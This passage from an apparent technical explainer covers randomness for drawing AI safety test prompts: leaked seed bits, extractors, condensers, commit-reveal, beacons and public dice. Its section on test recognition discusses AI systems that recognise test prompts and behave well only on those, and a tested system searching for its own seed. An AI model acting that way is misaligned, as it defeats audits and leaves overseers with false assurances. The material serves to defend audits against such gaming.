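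The number of bits an auditor should assume depends on how the prompts leaked. If the first 100 were left on a shared drive, discarding them is enough. If an insider read the whole list and chose which 100 to pass on, that choice can reveal up to about 800 bits about the other prompts.

If a generator computes the entire list from one seed, the seed must also be too long for anyone to recover from the leaked prompts. The auditor then relies on a computational assumption rather than a count of bits.

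### When no small number of bits is enough

A system that recognises test prompts does not need the seed, and its behaviour can depend on the whole draw. An auditor who treated this as a leak would have to count the whole draw as leaked, including all 128 bits of the seed, and the bound would then guarantee nothing.

Partial recognition shows why a fixed k is the wrong description. Suppose a system recognises a share r of the test prompts, whether or not they are dangerous, and behaves well on those. Only (1 − r) · n prompts still do their work, so the miss probability is (1 − p)^((1 − r) · n). Compared with the nominal value, it has grown by a factor that corresponds to

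k = r · n · log2 ( 1 / (1 − p) ).

For r = 0.9 and p = 0.001, k is 13 bits for a test of 10,000 prompts and 130 bits for one of 100,000. Because k grows with the test, no allowance fixed in advance will cover it. It is better for the auditor to count the prompts that remain. In the shorter test there are 1,000, and they miss the dangerous set 37 per cent of the time.

This repair fails if the system recognises dangerous test prompts more reliably than harmless ones, and it is useless if the system recognises them all. A system that recognises a test may not behave differently in it. In OpenAI's study, GPT-5.2 recognised traditional tests at least 98.9 per cent of the time. If a system recognised test prompts that often and behaved well on all the ones it recognised, at most 110 of 10,000 prompts could reveal dangerous behaviour, and the test would miss a dangerous set of base rate 0.001 about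 90 per cent of the time or more. Even with a perfect seed, the auditor would need at least 272,000 prompts to reduce the chance of a miss to 5 per cent.

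## Can lost unpredictability be restored?

Only with help from outside the seed. No fixed calculation repairs every flawed seed, but a second random string that the adversary cannot anticipate can undo most of the damage. An auditor can also organise the draw so that the adversary gets fewer bits in the first place, and this usually costs less. (Figures without a source are again worked arithmetic.)

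### Why hashing the seed does not help

Passing the seed through a cryptographic hash function does not stop an adversary who sets ten bits last, because they can hash all 1,024 possible seeds and submit the one whose test looks best. The hashes behave like independent random strings even when the seeds are very similar, so the chance of finding a test without dangerous prompts is still 4.5 per cent. A slow hash function changes little, because if each hash takes a second, the search takes 17 minutes on one computer and one second on 1,024 computers.

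Hashing repairs a generator that mixes badly, but no fixed function can improve every flawed source. Suppose f turns m-bit seeds into m′-bit strings, with m′ no larger than m. Consider the 2^(m′−k) outputs that the most seeds lead to. They make up a fraction 2^-k of all outputs, and at least that fraction of seeds leads to them. An adversary who draws the seed uniformly from those seeds removes at most k bits of min-entropy from it. The output then always lies among 2^(m′−k) strings, so it loses at least k bits.

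In *Condensing and Extracting Against Online Adversaries* (2024), Chattopadhyay, Ringach and colleagues call this limit folklore and give a version that tolerates a small error. By their formula, allowing an error of 1 per cent loosens the limit by at most 0.015 bits.

### A second random string

A seeded extractor avoids this limit by choosing the function f at random. It takes the flawed source and a second, uniform string. Researchers also call this string a seed, but here it is called the auxiliary string to avoid confusion. The adversary in the proof above had to know f to rank its outputs. If the auxiliary string selects f from a large family after the adversary has finished influencing the source, most functions in the family spread the remaining possibilities almost evenly.

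Dodis, Pietrzak and Wichs (2014), in *Key Derivation Without Entropy Waste*, set out the price. If the source has h bits of min-entropy, the best extractors produce an m-bit string whose distance from uniform is about

ε = √( 2^(m−h) ).

The source therefore needs m + 2 · log2(1/ε) bits of min-entropy, and an earlier theorem shows that no general-purpose method can manage with substantially fewer. In the running example, ε should be well below the miss probability of 4.5 × 10^-5. If ε is a hundredth of that probability, a 128-bit seed requires a source with about 170 bits of min-entropy. A raw 256-bit string could therefore lose about 86 bits of min-entropy and still be sufficient.

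The auxiliary string may be public, and one string can serve many extractions, but the source must be independent of it. Dodis and colleagues consider this assumption reasonable for biometric data and for some methods of exchanging keys. It is also reasonable for a noisy circuit that nobody can adjust. It fails when a developer contributes bits after reading the string, because the extractor is then just another fixed function.

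An auditor could draw the auxiliary string last, but an auditor who can produce a fresh, uniform string at that point could use it directly as the test's seed. The extractor is useful only if the trusted string is too short to serve as the seed or is also flawed.

Two-source extractors cover the second case. They need two independent sources, neither of which has to be uniform. Chattopadhyay and colleagues quote a formula by which two 128-bit strings that have each lost 43 bits could yield nearly 128 bits at the error above, apart from an unspecified constant. A randomly chosen function would almost certainly achieve this, but a practical one is harder to construct, and Chattopadhyay and colleagues describe constructing low-error two-source extractors as a major open problem.

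### Leaving a few bits lost

A safety test does not need a perfectly uniform seed. A condenser turns a flawed source into a string that still lacks g bits of min-entropy, up to an error ε. For any event of nominal probability μ, this gives

P(E) ≤ 2^g · μ + ε.

The auditor can make μ smaller by drawing more prompts. Each bit takes 693 prompts, as calculated earlier for a base rate of 0.001. *On the Existence of Seedless Condensers* (Chattopadhyay, Gurumukhani and Ringach, 2023) describes the same approach for randomised algorithms, which is to reduce the algorithm's own error by a factor of 2^(g+1) and then run it once on the condensed string. With g = 6 and a permitted miss probability of 5 per cent, the auditor needs 7,844 prompts instead of 2,995, which leaves half of the 5 per cent for the condenser's error.

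The same trade works for key derivation, which turns an imperfect source into a secret key. Dodis and colleagues give the example of a message authentication code with a 128-bit key. If the key is uniform, an attacker can break the code with probability 2^-64.

| Method | Min-entropy of the source | Limit on the attacker's success |
|---|---|---|
| Extractor | 256 bits | about 2^-64 |
| Extractor | 128 bits | no guarantee |
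| Earlier square-root bound | 192 bits | about 2^-64 |
| Earlier square-root bound | 128 bits | about 2^-32 |
| Dodis and colleagues' condenser | 138 bits | 2^-62.4 |
| Dodis and colleagues' condenser | 128 bits | 2^-57.9 |

The condenser is a hash function drawn at random from a family in which any few dozen outputs are independent of one another. The proof treats each possible value of the source as a ball and each key as a bin, and hashing a value throws its ball into a bin. A key is more likely than average if its bin holds more balls than average. With as many balls as bins, very few balls land in a bin holding more than about log2(1/δ) of them, where δ is the attacker's nominal chance of success. The key therefore lacks about log2 log2(1/δ) bits of min-entropy, or six bits for δ = 2^-64.

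The result covers unpredictability applications, such as preventing forgeries, and therefore the miss probability too. Suppose a raw string of 148 bits has lost 20 bits of min-entropy. Using it directly as a seed gives no useful limit on the miss probability in the running example, but condensing it to 128 bits first limits that probability to about 0.07 per cent, a loss of roughly four bits.

Using a condenser is still hard to justify for a single audit. Even the more efficient version needs an auxiliary string of about seven bits for every bit of the source, so the auditor would use about 1,000 good random bits to improve 128 weak ones. It makes more sense for a laboratory that runs many audits from the same hardware source and can reuse the auxiliary string.

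### Seeds built from honest and dishonest blocks

When several people contribute to a seed in turn, an auditor may know that most are honest but not which ones. Inspired by blockchains, Chattopadhyay and colleagues model this as a sequence of blocks. The honest blocks are uniform and independent, while an adversary chooses each of the remaining blocks after seeing all the blocks before it. The honest blocks can supply the auxiliary string, so a fixed function is no longer ruled out.

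If 51 of 100 blocks are honest, each half of the sequence contains at least one honest block. The condenser uses the first half as the flawed source and a few bits from each block of the second half as the auxiliary string. The honest bits in the second half are independent of the first half, but the adversary controls the other bits.

A lemma from the 2023 paper bounds the loss. If a condenser's output has h bits of min-entropy, up to an error ε, when all its input is honest, then it keeps at least h − b bits, up to an error 2^b · ε, when an adversary sets b input bits after seeing the rest. Both bounds follow from the general 2^k bound, because the adversary can make each output, and the rare event that the condenser fails, at most 2^b times as likely. With 20 adversarial bits, the output can lose 20 bits of min-entropy and an error of 2^-60 can grow to 2^-40. The designers therefore start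 with an error small enough to remain acceptable after it is multiplied by 2^b.

If only 50 blocks are honest, they may all lie in the first half, and the adversary then writes the whole second half knowing all of them. Chattopadhyay and colleagues proved in 2023 that no method can guarantee, in this case, an output whose min-entropy exceeds half its length by more than a constant number of bits. The 2024 paper shows that when 51 per cent of the blocks are honest and each block is 10,000 bits long, condensers exist with an entropy rate (min-entropy divided by length) of 99 per cent. It also gives explicit constructions, but they need longer blocks as the number of blocks grows.

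A rate of 99 per cent can still leave an auditor with a weak test, because the damage depends on the number of lost bits, not their share. If we ignore the unspecified constants in the formula from Chattopadhyay and colleagues, 100 blocks of 10,000 bits, 51 of them honest, give an output that lacks about 7,700 bits at an error of 2^-20. Even with 95 honest blocks, the output lacks about 130 of its 225,000 bits, and offsetting that loss would take 90,000 more prompts.

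Concatenating short contributions works better here than using the condensers. If each of 100 people contributes two bits, five dishonest people control ten of the 200 bits, and 49 control 98. The condensers are for applications that need a long string of good randomness. A test needs only a short seed and a generator that mixes well, so the auditor should ask each person for very few bits.

Extractors for such blocks also exist, provided that a small enough share of the blocks is dishonest. One construction in the 2024 paper uses the early blocks to elect a leader and outputs the leader's last block. This output is perfect if the leader is honest and worthless otherwise. An error of 1 per cent, which is acceptable for many algorithms, means here that the adversary may pick the test in one audit out of a hundred, a rate over 200 times the nominal miss probability.

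### What no exchange of messages can prevent

Goldreich, Goldwasser and Linial (1995), in *Fault-tolerant Computation in the Full Information Model*, proved a limit for every procedure in which people take turns speaking in public. If N people take part, then for any event of nominal probability μ there is some group of b people who can raise its probability to at least

μ^(1 − b/N).

The proof is short for two people, say a developer and an auditor. Let D be the highest probability of the event that the developer can force against an honest auditor, and A the highest that the auditor can force against an honest developer. Then D · A ≥ μ at every stage of the procedure. At the end, the event has either happened or not, so all three quantities are 1 or all are 0. Now step back to a stage where the developer moves, and suppose an honest developer would take option i with probability λ_i. A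 dishonest developer takes the best option, so D is at least every D_i, while A is the average of the A_i. Hence

D · A = sum over i of λ_i · D · A_i ≥ sum over i of λ_i · D_i · A_i ≥ sum over i of λ_i · μ_i = μ.

The same argument applies when the auditor moves, so D or A must be at least √μ. For N people, Goldreich and colleagues multiply the corresponding probabilities for all groups of size b and take a root to get the general exponent.

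The unavoidable loss for this event is (b/N) · log2(1/μ) bits. The next table applies the limit to the running test. Its last column assumes a procedure that exactly meets the limit, in which case the auditor needs 1/(1 − b/N) times as many prompts as with an honest seed.

| Dishonest share | Miss probability some group can reach | Bits | Prompts for p = 0.001, δ = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0045% | 0 | 2,995 |
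| 10% | 0.012% | 1.4 | 3,327 |
| 25% | 0.055% | 3.6 | 3,993 |
| 50% | 0.67% | 7.2 | 5,989 |

Known procedures come close. In the two-party protocol, as Goldreich (2003) summarizes it, neither party can force the outcome into a set with probability greater than the square root of the set's density. For more parties, the 1995 paper gives a procedure that replaces the square root with an exponent of 1 − c · b/N, where c is an unspecified constant.

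The two-party protocols reveal information gradually. Goldreich and colleagues illustrate this with two people who each hold a random 128-bit string, one of whom wants the strings to match. If both reveal their bits from left to right, a cheater who goes second in each round can copy the other's bits. If one starts at the left and the other at the right, the cheater must reveal half of the bits before seeing their counterparts, and succeeds with probability at most 2^-64.

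The limit holds for participants with unlimited computing power who have no private channels and cannot speak at the same time. Real participants cannot break good cryptography, so an audit can do better than the table shows.

### Freezing the system, then committing and revealing

The first step, as in the audit procedures described at the start, is to freeze everything except the seed. The developer and the auditor can publish hashes of the system's weights and settings, the pool, the generator and the scoring rules, and name the procedure that will produce the seed. This stops an adversary from moving the dangerous set after a leak or trying several generators. It does not stop anyone from influencing the seed, or the system from recognising the test. The auditor also has to check that users later receive the frozen system.

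Next come the contributions. Goldreich and colleagues point out that if the outcome is a sum of everybody's numbers, a single cheater who speaks last controls it completely. Committing first prevents this:

1. Each participant privately draws 128 random bits and publishes a hash of those bits together with their own name.
2. After a deadline, everyone publishes their bits, and anyone can check them against the hashes.
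3. The seed is the XOR of all the contributions.

One honest participant is enough, as with the sealed envelopes of dice rolls, as long as everyone reveals. The hash includes the participant's name because a cheater could otherwise copy someone's hash, later copy the revealed bits, and cancel that contribution out of the XOR. Participants who contribute only two bits must add random padding before hashing, or others could find those bits by trying all four possibilities.

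Commitments stop participants from adapting their contributions to what others reveal, but they can still withhold them, which Ethereum's last proposers can exploit. If three colluding participants wait until all the others have revealed, their gain depends on the rule for missing contributions.

| If a contribution is missing | Outcomes open to three colluders | Bits | Upper limit on the miss probability |
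|---|---|---|---|
| Leave it out, or use a default value | 8 | 3 | 0.036% |
| Exclude the withholder and start again | 4 | 2 | 0.018% |
| Start again with the same people, without limit | unlimited | no limit | 100% |
| Let the others reconstruct it | 1 | 0 | 0.0045% |

Goldreich and colleagues suggest the default value as a simple recovery rule for their own protocols. In commit-and-reveal, it still lets each colluder choose between two values, the one they committed to and the default. Reconstruction removes this choice by having each participant, while committing, also give the others encrypted shares of their contribution. A large enough group, for example any six of ten participants, can combine its shares to recover the contribution. Six colluders could then read the honest contributions early and choose their own accordingly, so the method relies on fewer than six participants being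 dishonest.

Fines deter withholding less than they appear to, because a withholder sees both outcomes before deciding and pays the fine only when withholding produces a clean test. To deter it, the fine must exceed the full value of passing the audit, not that value multiplied by a tiny probability. Adding prompts may be cheaper. At the prices assumed earlier, offsetting one lost bit costs about $69 for chat replies and $3,500 for long tasks.

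### Delay functions and public beacons

A delay function takes a long time to compute, even on many computers at once, but anyone can check the result quickly. The participants feed their combined contributions into it and use the output as the seed. If the deadline for contributions is ten minutes after the last honest one and the function takes an hour, the last contributor must decide whether to submit or withhold without knowing which choice would give them a better seed.

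A delay function stops an adversary who would try out options at the last moment, assuming that nobody can compute it more than six times as fast as expected and that the honest contributions were not public much earlier. The adversary has as many options as before but cannot evaluate them in time, so an auditor who doubts the speed estimate should still count the lost bits of min-entropy.

A public beacon publishes random values at fixed times. The auditor has to say in advance which value they will use, since a free choice of date would add bits of control over the seed. The beacon's operator remains a risk, since they may know the value early or choose it. Combining two beacons by XOR helps only if neither operator can see the other's value before fixing their own.

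A lottery draw has independent witnesses but yields few bits. Picking six numbers from 49 has about 14 million possible outcomes, or 23.7 bits, so an auditor would need three draws to reach 71 bits.

A blockchain has many operators, some of whom may be dishonest. Chattopadhyay and colleagues cite a proof that nobody can extract nearly uniform bits from Bitcoin if an adversary has even a small constant chance of corrupting each block. Their condensers still apply, but the auditor would have to allow for the bits of min-entropy they don't restore.

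### Rolling dice in public

Colorado's election officials avoid most of this machinery by rolling dice in public. Colorado Department of State's *Colorado Begins Post-Election Audit of 2025 Coordinated Election* (2025) describes a meeting at which they rolled 20 ten-sided dice, one for each digit of the seed. The state published the digits, and its open-source software used them to select the ballots that each county had to examine. Twenty fair digits have 66.4 bits of min-entropy.

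Public dice rolls protect the seed from a distant adversary, even a developer with great computing power, because no one can calculate a roll in advance. The 20 rolls needed for a seed take only a few minutes. People in the room can still bias the seed. A die that always shows the same digit removes 3.3 bits of min-entropy. If an official may declare a roll invalid after seeing it, at most once per die, the probability of a particular digit can rise from 10 to 19 per cent, which loses 0.93 bits per die, or 18.5 bits over the whole seed. Officials can prevent this by announcing beforehand which rolls count, for example every die that comes to rest inside a box.

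Timing matters as much as the dice, because anyone can compute the entire test once the digits are public. If the developer can still change the system then, the leak is complete. The tested system might also use its first prompts to search for the seed, as with the 32-bit seed earlier. A million processors, each checking a billion seeds per second, would need about 28 hours to try all 10^20 seeds of 20 digits. Few tested systems could use that much computing power unnoticed, and rolling 39 dice instead of 20 puts the search out of reach for all of them.
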